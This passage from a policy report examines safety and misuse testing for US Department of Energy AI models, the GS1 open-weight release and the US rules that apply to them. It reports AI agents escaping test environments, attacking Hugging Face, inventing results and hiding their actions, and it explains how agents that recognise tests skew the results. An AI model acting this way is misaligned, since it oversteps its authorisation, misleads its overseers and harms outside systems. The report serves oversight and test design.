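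METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators used AI models to help read the records, and METR's chief scientist found these models "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. A laboratory that uses one model to supervise another could have the same problem.

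### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of runs. At that rate, a tester who made only 10 runs would have roughly a 43% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

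In May, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from several major developers acted against their users' intentions. These included escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what the agent had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents and outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Reporting is still voluntary, so the 44 known cases are weak evidence of how often such incidents happen.

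None of the published accounts involves a DOE agent. But the Genesis platform gives scientists access to commercial frontier models, and URSA has used OpenAI's models from the start.

### Accidents that call for adversarial tests

No malicious person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so under the definitions used here the incident was a technical failure. The agents still behaved much like an attacker, trying one route after another, passing on what worked and coming back after OpenAI had closed the first opening. A laboratory can still use the distinction between technical risk and misuse to identify who caused the harm, but can no longer rely on it to choose which test to use.

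Random sampling of ordinary work would probably have missed this behaviour, because it depended so much on the task. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

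Scientists often give agents impossible tasks without knowing it, since nobody can be sure in advance that, for example, an alloy with the desired properties exists. A sample made up mostly of solvable tasks would therefore give a misleadingly low failure rate.

The risk of escape also grows with the number of agents, as an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. If each of 1,200 independent agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its test environment, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. If agents can share what they find, one success may let all of them out. Any laboratory that runs hundreds of agents at once, as DOE plans to, has the same problem.

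Testers therefore have to create the conditions in which an agent is most likely to overstep its limits. For a laboratory agent, they could:

- break a simulator and see whether the agent reports the fault or invents results, as URSA did
- set a goal that no material can meet
- leave a fake password where the agent will find it, and record whether it tries to use it
- send a message from another agent that claims to authorize a forbidden action
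- order the agent to stop halfway through a long task

The forged message is a realistic test because one of OpenAI's agents hesitated over an action against Hugging Face, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Long tasks also deserve extra attention. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning caused most of the problems, and Tong and colleagues found that a version of a DeepSeek model optimized for long reasoning was less safe on several measures than the ordinary version.

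### When an agent recognizes a test

Such tests are less informative if the agent knows that it is being tested. Let r be the share of tests that it recognizes, a its rate of bad behaviour in those tests, and b its rate when it thinks the work is real. Testers will observe

ra + (1 − r)b

but they want to know b. If an agent recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, and b is 1%, the testers will see a rate of only 0.1%. More runs would not fix this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

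Tests can also overstate risk, because an agent may take more risks when it treats the task as a game. OpenAI's agents treated their evaluation as a test and spent much of their effort reasoning about the scorer, so they may have taken more risks than the same model would when working for a chemist. Laboratories can reduce the problem by building tests from real past projects and checking the logs of real work for the same behaviour. They can also check the agent's written reasoning for references to a possible test, although an agent might detect one without mentioning it.

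### The test site as a hazard

Tests without safeguards may involve many copies of a model at once and tasks that require attacking something, which makes the test site one of the most dangerous places to run the model. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, OpenAI left out the usual guardrails because it assumed the agents would stay inside the test environment, and staff did not monitor the evaluation system by default. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

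A government laboratory faces the same problem when it tests an unprotected model or uploads one to a testbed such as Mjölnir. It would be safer to use separate machines with no route to the internet, keep real passwords and data off them, and have someone outside the test team who can shut everything down. Installing software is a weak point because almost every scientific agent needs outside packages. A laboratory could copy approved packages onto the machines before the test and then disconnect the machines.

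These precautions make tests slower and perhaps less realistic. A laboratory agent with no network and no real instruments may never encounter the situations in which it would go wrong. This is a reason to add realism in stages, starting with fake instruments and accounts.

### Was it only misconfiguration?

These can reasonably be seen as mostly ordinary engineering mistakes. OpenAI asked models to hack, removed their safeguards, left a flawed service within their reach and did not watch closely. Anthropic's evaluations were also misconfigured. When OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, using the public ChatGPT's system prompt and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. On this view, a national laboratory that configures its systems properly faces little risk.

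Misconfiguration explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. One agent wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others saw the same message board and refused to take part, so opportunity alone did not determine what an agent did. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized communication had increased during training that contributed to the model. URSA overwrote its data file during a routine statistics task, though nobody had asked it to hack anything.

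The hundredfold drop is good news, but it comes from OpenAI's own test after the event, and a lower rate can still produce incidents over enough runs. If 5% of unprotected runs led to an attempt, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.05%, or about 50 attempts in 100,000 runs. Large computing centres will always have some configuration errors. Fixing them is probably the quickest way to reduce the risk, but a laboratory also needs to know what its agents will do when they find an error it missed.

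### Gil's red and blue teams

The Genesis Mission's own red teams address a different threat, that of an attacker trying to break in. "We're going to use the most powerful AI network to attack ourselves," Darío Gil told FedScoop in February. He said a blue team would defend the platform with equally powerful AI.

This work would also help against misbehaving agents, since they can use the same weaknesses as a human intruder. But an agent on the Genesis platform starts inside, with a valid account and a legitimate task, so it can submit a ruinous job or overwrite a dataset its user has permission to change without stealing a password. A red team that starts outside the platform will not learn what a materials agent does when its simulator breaks. DOE could also test this by giving some of its own agents ordinary scientific work, arranging for the work to go wrong, and having the blue team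 watch them.

Gil's plan also resembles the kind of exercise that went wrong at OpenAI, because it has powerful AI try to break into computer systems. DOE should run those attacks on a copy of the platform that is cut off from the laboratories' real data and instruments.

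## What US orders, bills and agreements require

A scattered set of presidential orders, memoranda, bills and one voluntary accord determines whether anyone has to test a model that the government builds. Some have been replaced, others never became law, and those in force contain little about models built for research.

### Test tools and lists of risks, 2023–2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told DOE to build tools for testing AI. Section 4.1(b) (Federal Register, 2023) gave the department 270 days to plan these tools and testbeds for running repeatable tests. At a minimum, the tools had to show whether an AI system could produce outputs that pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security "threats or hazards". DOE also had to develop guardrails against these risks. Most of the list concerns misuse, although "hazards"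 could also include accidents. The section does not distinguish companies' models from the government's or set any consequence for a bad result.

Section 4.2 applied only to companies, which had to report their red-team results and security measures to the government. The general threshold was a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it was only 10^23. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each unit of data, which for a genome model is a letter of DNA. Evo 2 would therefore have needed about

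6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

operations, more than 20 times the biological threshold. But President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, a month before Evo 2 came out. No later order or bill described here has a lower threshold for biological models.

Senators Manchin and Murkowski's proposed *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have authorized DOE's planned FASST models. As introduced, the bill required DOE to evaluate and mitigate the risks of AI systems, starting with a list of risks relevant to its missions. Five of the list's seven required entries cover risks such as help with nuclear weapons, malware and damage to public trust. The other two are AI that deceives or opposes its operators and AI that acts on its own against human intentions. The bill therefore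 covered technical risk as well as misuse, but in the policy groups' sense of the term, and a surrogate model that simply returns a wrong number does not clearly fit any of the seven entries.

The bill would have covered DOE's own models because it tied the list to the department's missions. It had no provision for what DOE should do if a model had poor test results. A Senate committee struck out this text and reported an amended version in November 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

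Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, is the clearest case of a misuse test that applies to government models. Section 3.3(f)(iii) of the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* required DOE, mainly through the NNSA, to seek the capability to test quickly whether AI models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. DOE was to prepare automated tests, an interface for human red teams, computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, and a secure way to transfer "United States Government, open-weight, and proprietary models" to the testing facilities. The section did not require DOE to test every government model, and it set no limit that a model had to meet. The 120-day deadline fell in February 2025, after Biden had left office.

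### Rules for agencies' own use of AI

A framework published alongside NSM-25 covered agencies' own AI in national security systems. It banned some uses and required risk assessments and testing for others that could do serious harm. Agencies had to check whether a system worked well enough for its purpose, which is mostly a test for technical risk.

For other government work, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely impact. The agency must then monitor the system and maintain suitable human oversight. If the system cannot meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants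 a waiver. None of the DOE testing provisions has a consequence this strong.

The memorandum exempts research and national security systems, so whether a model must be tested can depend on how it is used. For example, the White House says that under the July expansion of the Genesis Mission, the Department of Veterans Affairs will use DOE's supercomputers to train models on veterans' health records and genetic data to detect disease early. Scientists developing such a model can treat the work as exempt research. If a veterans' hospital later uses the model to decide who gets treatment, that use is high-impact and requires testing, even if the model's weights have not changed.

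This makes sense for ordinary errors, because a bad diagnosis does little harm until somebody acts on it. It works less well for misuse, because a research model can be dangerous as soon as the wrong person has access. An agent may also cause an accident during research, as URSA did when it overwrote a data file while it was still experimental.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would require DOE to set up a testing programme within 90 days and developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part.

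The bill explicitly covers both accidents and misuse. DOE would collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", a term that includes weaponization by an adversary, loss of control, deception of the system's operators, and threats to the reliability of critical infrastructure. Loss of control includes any case where a system operates beyond the scope its operators intended. URSA's replacement of a data file with invented data and the attack on Hugging Face would probably both count under that wording.

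DOE would run the tests, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. It would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties, but only "to the extent feasible". Each developer would receive a report on the risks found.

Under the bill, a developer that refuses to take part in testing, or withholds the code, training data or weights that DOE requests, could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperates fully could release its system even after an alarming report. The results would inform a plan for permanent oversight, which DOE would send to Congress within 360 days and which could recommend licensing.

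The bill would cover few of the government's science models, because it applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. By the same rule of thumb as before, Oak Ridge's FORGE, with 25.6 billion parameters, would have needed about 650 trillion words or word fragments of training text to reach that threshold. A Genesis model with a trillion parameters could reach it with about 17 trillion. But the bill covers only developers who build a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, so a laboratory that kept its model for its own scientists could argue that it was exempt. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to approve it.

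LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. A larger draft bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes sections with the same headings as this one, including one on an AI evaluation programme.

### What the Genesis order leaves out

The White House order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 applies directly to models that the government builds. It requires DOE to meet standards for cybersecurity, classification and supply chains, and to vet users to "the highest standards", but it does not require anyone to test the models for accidents or misuse. These requirements make theft and misuse harder, but DOE could meet them without knowing how much a model could help a vetted user make a weapon, or how often it would give an honest user a wrong answer.

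The order's closest provision to accident prevention gave DOE 240 days to review the capabilities of robotic laboratories and the "technical and operational standards needed". Those standards could cover hazards, although the order does not specify this.

DOE must also report to the president every year on the platform's status, its integration across the laboratories, user engagement, research results, partnerships, and any further authority or support it needs. The order does not require test results or incident counts. Officials who want to look good in the report therefore have more reason to add users and publish discoveries than to look for failures.

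DOE could fix much of this without a new law. The order already requires it to write standard agreements for sharing models and rules for outside collaborators. DOE could also require every model on the platform to come with test results for both accident and misuse risks and a description of unsuitable uses.

### The orders and accord of 2026

Two presidential directives followed in June 2026. The first, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns cyberattacks. It calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and has the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorize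 mandatory licensing or approval before release.

A government-built model could presumably meet the cyber threshold, but the voluntary process is designed for developers outside the government, and DOE is not among the agencies the order names. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety towards security against external threats, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. The government has sometimes acted more forcefully, however. The service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

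Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced NSM-25. ExecutiveGov reports that it also rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework for agencies' own AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to the Secretary of Energy, among other officials, so the new policy applies to the weapons laboratories.

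NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. "Reliable" and "robust" fit the laboratories' idea of technical risk, while "steerable" and "controllable" fit the policy groups' idea. CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* (2026) says the memorandum also updates the rules on testing and risk management. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to comply with its protections for privacy and other rights.

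The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) states that prior approval is required to disable, degrade or modify an AI system on which American forces depend. When a test reveals that a model gives dangerous advice in one situation, the model could keep giving that advice if its supplier had to wait for permission to install a fix. But the rule can also prevent accidents caused by sudden changes to a working system. Agencies could keep that benefit and avoid the delay by agreeing on an emergency procedure in advance.

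On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

- technical and operational controls, including monitoring during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
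- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The accord covers both accidents and misuse. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also calls for companies to monitor their models' alignment and ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways", as happened at Hugging Face. Companies must fix the problems they find, but the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord sets no common test method or auditor.

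The companies that signed the accord have promised outside audits. No national laboratory signed it, so DOE has made no such promise for its own models. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. If Congress does, it will have to decide whether the law covers government developers.

A separate order on the same day told agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If future rules apply to "Super Intelligence" and the definition requires broad, humanlike abilities, those rules might not cover a weather model or a grid surrogate, even if it could cause serious harm.

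### Which models the rules cover

The table shows how each order, bill or agreement treats accidents, misuse and the government's own models, and its status in autumn 2026. "Named" means the text mentions the risk, whether or not it requires a test.

| Instrument | Status | Technical risk | Misuse risk | Government's own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.1(b) (2023) | Rescinded | Barely | Named | Not excluded |
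| Department of Energy AI Act, as introduced (2024) | Lapsed | Named, mainly as deception and loss of control | Named | Covered |
| NSM-25, section 3.3(f)(iii) (2024) | Replaced | Not separately | Named, for nuclear and radiological risks | Covered by name |
| NSM-25 framework (2024) | Apparently rescinded | Named | Some banned uses | Covered when used for national security |
| M-25-21 (2025) | In force | Testing required for high-impact uses | Not the main concern | Covered in use, except for research and national security systems |
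| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | In committee | Named | Named | Mostly not covered |
| Genesis order (2025) | In force | No testing required | Security and vetting, but no testing | Covered |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | In force | Not the main concern | Named, for cyberattacks | Unclear |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | In force | Named | Security measures | Covered when used for national security |
| White House accord (2026) | Voluntary | Named | Named | Not covered |

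The texts only partly follow a division in which misuse rules apply mainly to companies' models and accident rules mainly to agencies' use of AI, so government-built science models do not fall entirely between the two. NSM-25 planned misuse tests for government models too, and the Manchin–Murkowski bill would have had DOE consider both risks across its missions. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the accord, which are aimed at companies, also deal with loss of control.

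The pattern fits the documents now in force much better. Executive Order 14409 and the accord, which address misuse most specifically, depend on companies volunteering. M-25-21 contains the only detailed testing requirement, and whether it applies depends on how an agency uses a model. The documents that came closest to covering a laboratory's own model for both accidents and misuse have lapsed or been replaced.

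Suppose a DOE laboratory trains an unclassified genome model for its crop biologists. Executive Order 14409 is about cyber capabilities, and the laboratory has not signed the accord. M-25-21 exempts research. NSPM-11 would apply if a national security agency adopted the model, but in this case none has. The Genesis order requires secure computers and vetted users. None of these documents clearly requires the laboratory to find out whether the model's designs are often toxic or whether someone could use it to improve a pathogen.

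Although rules written for AI leave this gap, other rules still apply. A robot that mixes chemicals at a laboratory has to meet DOE's worker-safety requirements whether or not an AI model controls it, and classification law protects weapons information in a model's output as it does on paper. Laboratories can also test models voluntarily, as Oak Ridge did with FORGE. But a laboratory that skips such tests may not be breaking any rule, and voluntary work is the easiest to cut when a deadline is tight.

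### Who should test the builder

DOE builds models, uses them in its own research and tests them. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it would also test companies' models, although it works with some of those companies. DOE might be lenient with a partner, or a company might fear that DOE would learn from the company's code and weights. Executive Order 14110 limited DOE's evaluation work to guarding against threats, and Executive Order 14409 promises confidentiality and protection of intellectual property. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains no such protections.

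Keeping much of the testing inside the laboratories has advantages. Their staff have the clearances to handle weapons information and know which physical conditions are likely to make a model fail. A new agency would need years to recruit similar people, probably from the laboratories. Sending a model elsewhere also creates another copy that a spy could steal. And because every update can introduce new faults, on-site testers can check a model more often than an outside body that visits twice a year.

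A laboratory that has spent years on a model has reasons not to look too hard for problems. This bias matters more in misuse tests than in tests of forecast accuracy. Developers of a weather model cannot easily dispute rain gauge readings that contradict its forecast. A misuse test has no such reference, and its result depends on how long and how cleverly the red team searches, so a team that stops early can honestly report that it found nothing.

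The United States has faced this problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated it until Congress split the agency in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation of civilian reactors, and the research and weapons work eventually moved to DOE. DOE continued to oversee the safety of its own weapons facilities. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that reviews those facilities and sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary must respond but can reject them.

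An outside body for AI could be built from CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of the centre (then called CAISI), with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, compared with the centre's $10 million budget. One estimate suggests that it would need only 128 to 512 advanced processors. Security would be harder, because testers who hold a model's weights have to protect them from foreign governments. The proposal calls for a core facility with no outside network connection and would use DOE's computers for less sensitive tests.

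The Federation of American Scientists proposal mainly covers companies' frontier models. For models built by DOE, the arrangement would also need protection from DOE's influence. If DOE controlled the computers and lent most of the experts, it could delay an awkward test or move a persistent tester to another project. The outside body would need its own money and the right to choose its tests, even if it ran them on DOE's computers.

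A sensible division would let laboratories do most of the accuracy testing, while the outside body keeps some measurements hidden from the developers. For misuse tests and for agents that might overstep their limits, the outside body should choose the red team, set its level of effort and see the full logs. Blind evaluation, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also proposes, would help with written answers, because a chemist who does not know whether an answer came from Argonne or a company has less reason to be generous.

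The outside body also needs some influence over DOE's decisions. DOE could agree in advance to delay a model's release when results exceed a set limit, and to explain any exception to Congress, in a classified report if necessary. Without such a commitment, DOE could reject the body's advice, as it can with the nuclear safety board's. Even a purely advisory body would be an improvement if its findings reached people outside the department, because the Genesis order does not require DOE to tell anyone how its models performed in safety tests.

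## Genesis-Science-1 and the release of open weights

Genesis-Science-1 (GS1) is a language model for scientific research that DOE and Arcee AI, a San Francisco company, announced on 22 July 2026. They plan to publish its weights. DOE could not recall the weights after release, so tests for dangerous abilities have to come before it.

### Who builds GS1 and who checks it

Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, built on the next generation of the company's Trinity models. The largest Trinity model so far has 400 billion parameters. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, reports the company's claim that its entire 2025 model range cost about $20 million to build.

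According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company secures the computers, curates the data, trains the model, builds the software around it, and evaluates and releases it. Scientists at DOE's laboratories supply data, define typical research tasks, design evaluations and validate the results. Laboratory material must pass DOE's release review before Arcee can use it. The announcement does not identify anyone who could stop the release over a safety problem.

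GS1 will train in "workbenches", which are copies of real research projects with their code, data, logs, half-finished results and failures. The first workbenches cover updating old supercomputer code, analysing experiments, running simulations, materials science and energy systems. A typical task might be to take over an old Fortran program and a set of contradictory logs, then decide what to run next.

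The model will work inside what Arcee calls a governed execution system. This software limits GS1 to approved tools in an environment closed off from other systems. It also keeps a record of the model's prompts, commands, code changes and conclusions, which would help expose invented results like URSA's. People will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and GS1 will not get unrestricted access to DOE's computers.

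To succeed at a task, GS1 must carry the work from plan to report, revise its approach when the evidence changes, recover when a tool fails, and leave a record that another researcher can inspect. Graders will need to check how it recovers, because URSA responded to an unreadable data file by replacing it with invented data.

### The five gates for contributions

GS1 is the first model in the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which DOE launched publicly on 7 August. DOE is asking outside organizations for open-weight models, training data and help adapting models to particular fields. It wants the models to have "transparent provenance" (Department of Energy, 2026).

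Offers of data, tests and research environments go through five gates, in this order: scientific fit, "rights and handling", the readiness of experts and evaluations, "technical integration" and final selection. DOE governs the review, with advice from universities, laboratories and companies, according to the initiative's website, which is hosted at Argonne (Department of Energy, 2026). The website does not define the gates.

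None of the names refers to misuse or tampering. "Rights and handling" might cover dangerous information, and "technical integration" might include a search for poisoned data, but a reviewer could also read them as covering only copyright and file formats. Applicants first submit only a description, so nobody can inspect the data until later. In the first round, organizations had to apply by 14 August and, if selected, deliver their data by 28 August, which left little time to look for a few false documents in a large collection.

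The initiative also accepts training material and held-out tests, which developers keep out of training. One organization may contribute both if they are distinct. But if both come from the same simulation project, GS1 could do well on the test by using memorized details of that project.

### No release by early December

By early December 2026, GS1 did not appear to have come out, and no technical report or safety evaluation of it appeared to be public. In July, Arcee promised to release it "later this year" with a technical report and public demonstrations. FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* described it in August as under development. Arcee AI's home page, *Building Open Intelligence*, offers three Trinity models and lists GS1 only as an announcement.

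Arcee could still meet its schedule, but it would have little time for testing. The first outside contributions to post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to carry out tasks, were due on 14 September. That left Arcee about 15 weeks before the end of the year to train on them, test the model, fix any problems and test it again.

### What DOE's model teams test

DOE's wider evaluation work gives some idea of what its laboratories might check. The department's *ModCon* (2026), a slide deck on the consortium that develops Genesis models and agents, shows separate teams for evaluation, under Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley, and for AI security and safety, under Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Another team, co-led by Franck Cappello of Argonne, ranks models on a leaderboard and measures how much they speed up scientific work. The department's *Genesis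 Mission Models Team* lists four qualities that the laboratories test and describes a shared catalogue with a data sheet for each model and agent.

The following table sorts these qualities, and the published requirements for GS1, by the risk they address:

| Published criterion or control | Technical risk | Misuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Yes | Only if it includes resistance to attempts to get past safeguards |
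| Generalizability | Yes | No |
| Scientific validity | Yes | No |
| Safety | Probably | Unclear, because DOE does not define it |
| GS1 completes a workflow with sound evidence | Yes | No |
| DOE reviews laboratory data before training | Partly | Yes, if reviewers remove dangerous information |
| People approve GS1's sensitive actions | Yes | Yes, but only inside the execution system |

The published criteria address error much more clearly than misuse. Neither the slides nor the fact sheet gives a metric, a pass mark or a result. ModCon may have published more in its papers or code, but no misuse criteria for GS1 appear to be public.

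ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes a free package of practical guidance from ModCon that AI coding tools can use when a researcher asks for help with tasks such as a software safety review. The package also covers evaluating and monitoring agents. It could prevent accidents among researchers who choose to use it, but it does not set a standard that a model must meet before release.

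### How open weights change accident risk

Publishing the weights lets many more people look for errors. If ten laboratories each give the same version 3,000 different questions typical of their work and find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.01%, compared with 0.1% from one laboratory's tests alone. Outsiders can also test conditions that the developer never considered.

In practice, not everyone could do this with GS1. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, far more than one graphics processor can hold. The instructions for Intern S1 Pro, a downloadable science model of that size from Shanghai, warn that it is difficult to run with ordinary software and recommend specialized programs. Smaller institutions would probably have to rent access from a company that hosts the model.

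The weights alone also do not show what data the model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Arcee has promised the weights, a technical report and some public workbenches for GS1, but not the full training data. Without that data, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it included test questions or whether somebody had poisoned part of it.

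A laboratory with its own copy of the model can keep the same version for years, which lets another team repeat an analysis with exactly the same model. But the laboratory may also keep a fault that the developer has since fixed. The developer can correct a hosted model for everyone at once, but with open weights it can only publish a new version and ask people to install it. If 1,000 institutions run a faulty model and 70% of them update, 300 still have the fault, and the developer may not know which ones.

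Users may also leave out the execution system. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* acknowledges that open weights do not replace permissions, closed test environments or audit logs, and makes each institution responsible for its own. A small university might connect GS1 to its instruments with simpler software that keeps no log and never asks for approval. OpenAI measured a large drop in attacks with ChatGPT's ordinary software in place, which suggests that leaving such software out could matter a great deal. Testers therefore need to know how GS1 behaves in the kinds of software people will use, as well as in Arcee's.

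### How open weights change misuse risk

DOE can see who uses a model on the Genesis platform and close their accounts, but someone who downloads the model needs no account and can try to misuse it as many times as they like without anyone noticing. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but a person planning an attack is unlikely to obey it.

Retraining the model to stop refusing requests also takes little computing. By the earlier rule of thumb, retraining on 100 million pieces of text would need 1/100,000 of the computing for an original run on 10 trillion. Teaching the model what was excluded from its original training data may be harder, as *Deep Ignorance* suggests for language models.

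Once the weights are public, the chance that safeguards fail (S in the earlier formula for expected harm, A × S × U × H) is close to 1 for any attacker able to retrain the model. Developers have little influence over the number of attackers (A) or the harm a successful attack does (H), so their main option is to reduce uplift (U), which they can do only before release. Tests without safeguards are useful for any model, but for an open-weight model they show what the public will have. A red team should also retrain the model and add search tools, because attackers can do both.

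A clean result still leaves some doubt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the red team would find such an ability 80% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the remaining chance is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

After releasing open weights, a developer cannot add a filter or shut the model down if a dangerous ability comes to light a year later, as it could with a hosted model. An open release therefore needs a larger margin of safety than a hosted one with the same test results. DOE expects new contribution deadlines every three months, and any version trained on those contributions would need its own tests.

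### Reasons for openness

DOE wants laboratories to be able to run a model on their own computers, adapt it to their field and avoid depending on a company's online service. It also says open weights would support reproducible science and give more researchers access to advanced AI. Misha Laskin runs Reflection AI, which also supplies open models to the national laboratories. In Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, he argues that scientists need to take a model apart, as engineers would take apart a rocket.

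Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, also made a national argument, saying that a country "cannot lead in AI if everything it leads in is closed". The company admires China's open models but thinks that institutions with sensitive work should care who trained a model and which country's laws apply to its maker. Duraisamy (2026), in *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*, wrote that all the best open-weight models came from China and called this an immediate crisis for American science. According to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress in November to restrict new uses of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and national security systems unless they have independently evaluated safeguards. Independent evaluation would be reasonable for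 GS1 in such systems too, since an American model can also be wrong or easy to misuse.

The shortage of American models has eased since Arcee made its case. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that the two companies released open models in October, and Amazon followed in December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. These releases weaken the argument that American institutions have no alternative, but also the case against releasing GS1, because an attacker who can already download Ergo would gain only what GS1 does better than Ergo.

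GS1's main advantage would probably come from its unusual training data. Arcee wants the partial runs, compiler errors and failures that published papers leave out. This data could teach a model to troubleshoot, which is what beginners need help with. Testers should therefore focus their misuse tests on the fields where the laboratories have contributed the most data.

### Objections and staged release

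Critics of open weights cite safety, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race* (2026). Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it. The main objection to releasing GS1 is that some of its benefits do not require publication. DOE could give each national laboratory a copy to keep, study and adapt without releasing the weights publicly. Supporters can answer that this would exclude most universities and smaller companies, and that DOE would not learn of the errors they might find.

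As a compromise, DOE could release GS1 in stages, first letting outside testers use it through a hosted service, then giving the weights to vetted institutions, and publishing them only if nothing alarming turns up. Selected contributors will already get early access for evaluation, which could serve as the first stage. The 2024 proposal to tie release to test results would fit this approach, with a limit to meet before each stage.

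In the middle stage, a small risk of a leak at each institution adds up to a large one overall. If 50 institutions hold the weights and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking them through theft or carelessness, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 40%. DOE should test the model for misuse by the public before this stage, even if it doesn't plan to publish the weights.

Delaying release also becomes less useful as other open models improve. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task they can complete. Withholding an ability that others will soon publish gives defenders a few months they could use to prepare. DOE could protect knowledge that exists only in its own data for much longer by withholding it.

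A partial release uses this difference by keeping the most sensitive data for a version available only to vetted users. DOE could also publish the workbenches and tests without the weights. Outsiders could then check other models on the same tasks, but they could not examine GS1 itself.

### An illustrative joint test plan

The following illustrative plan is for an imaginary open-weight model similar to GS1. The numbers are invented, and neither DOE nor Arcee has proposed the plan.

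| Risk | Question | Method | Pass condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
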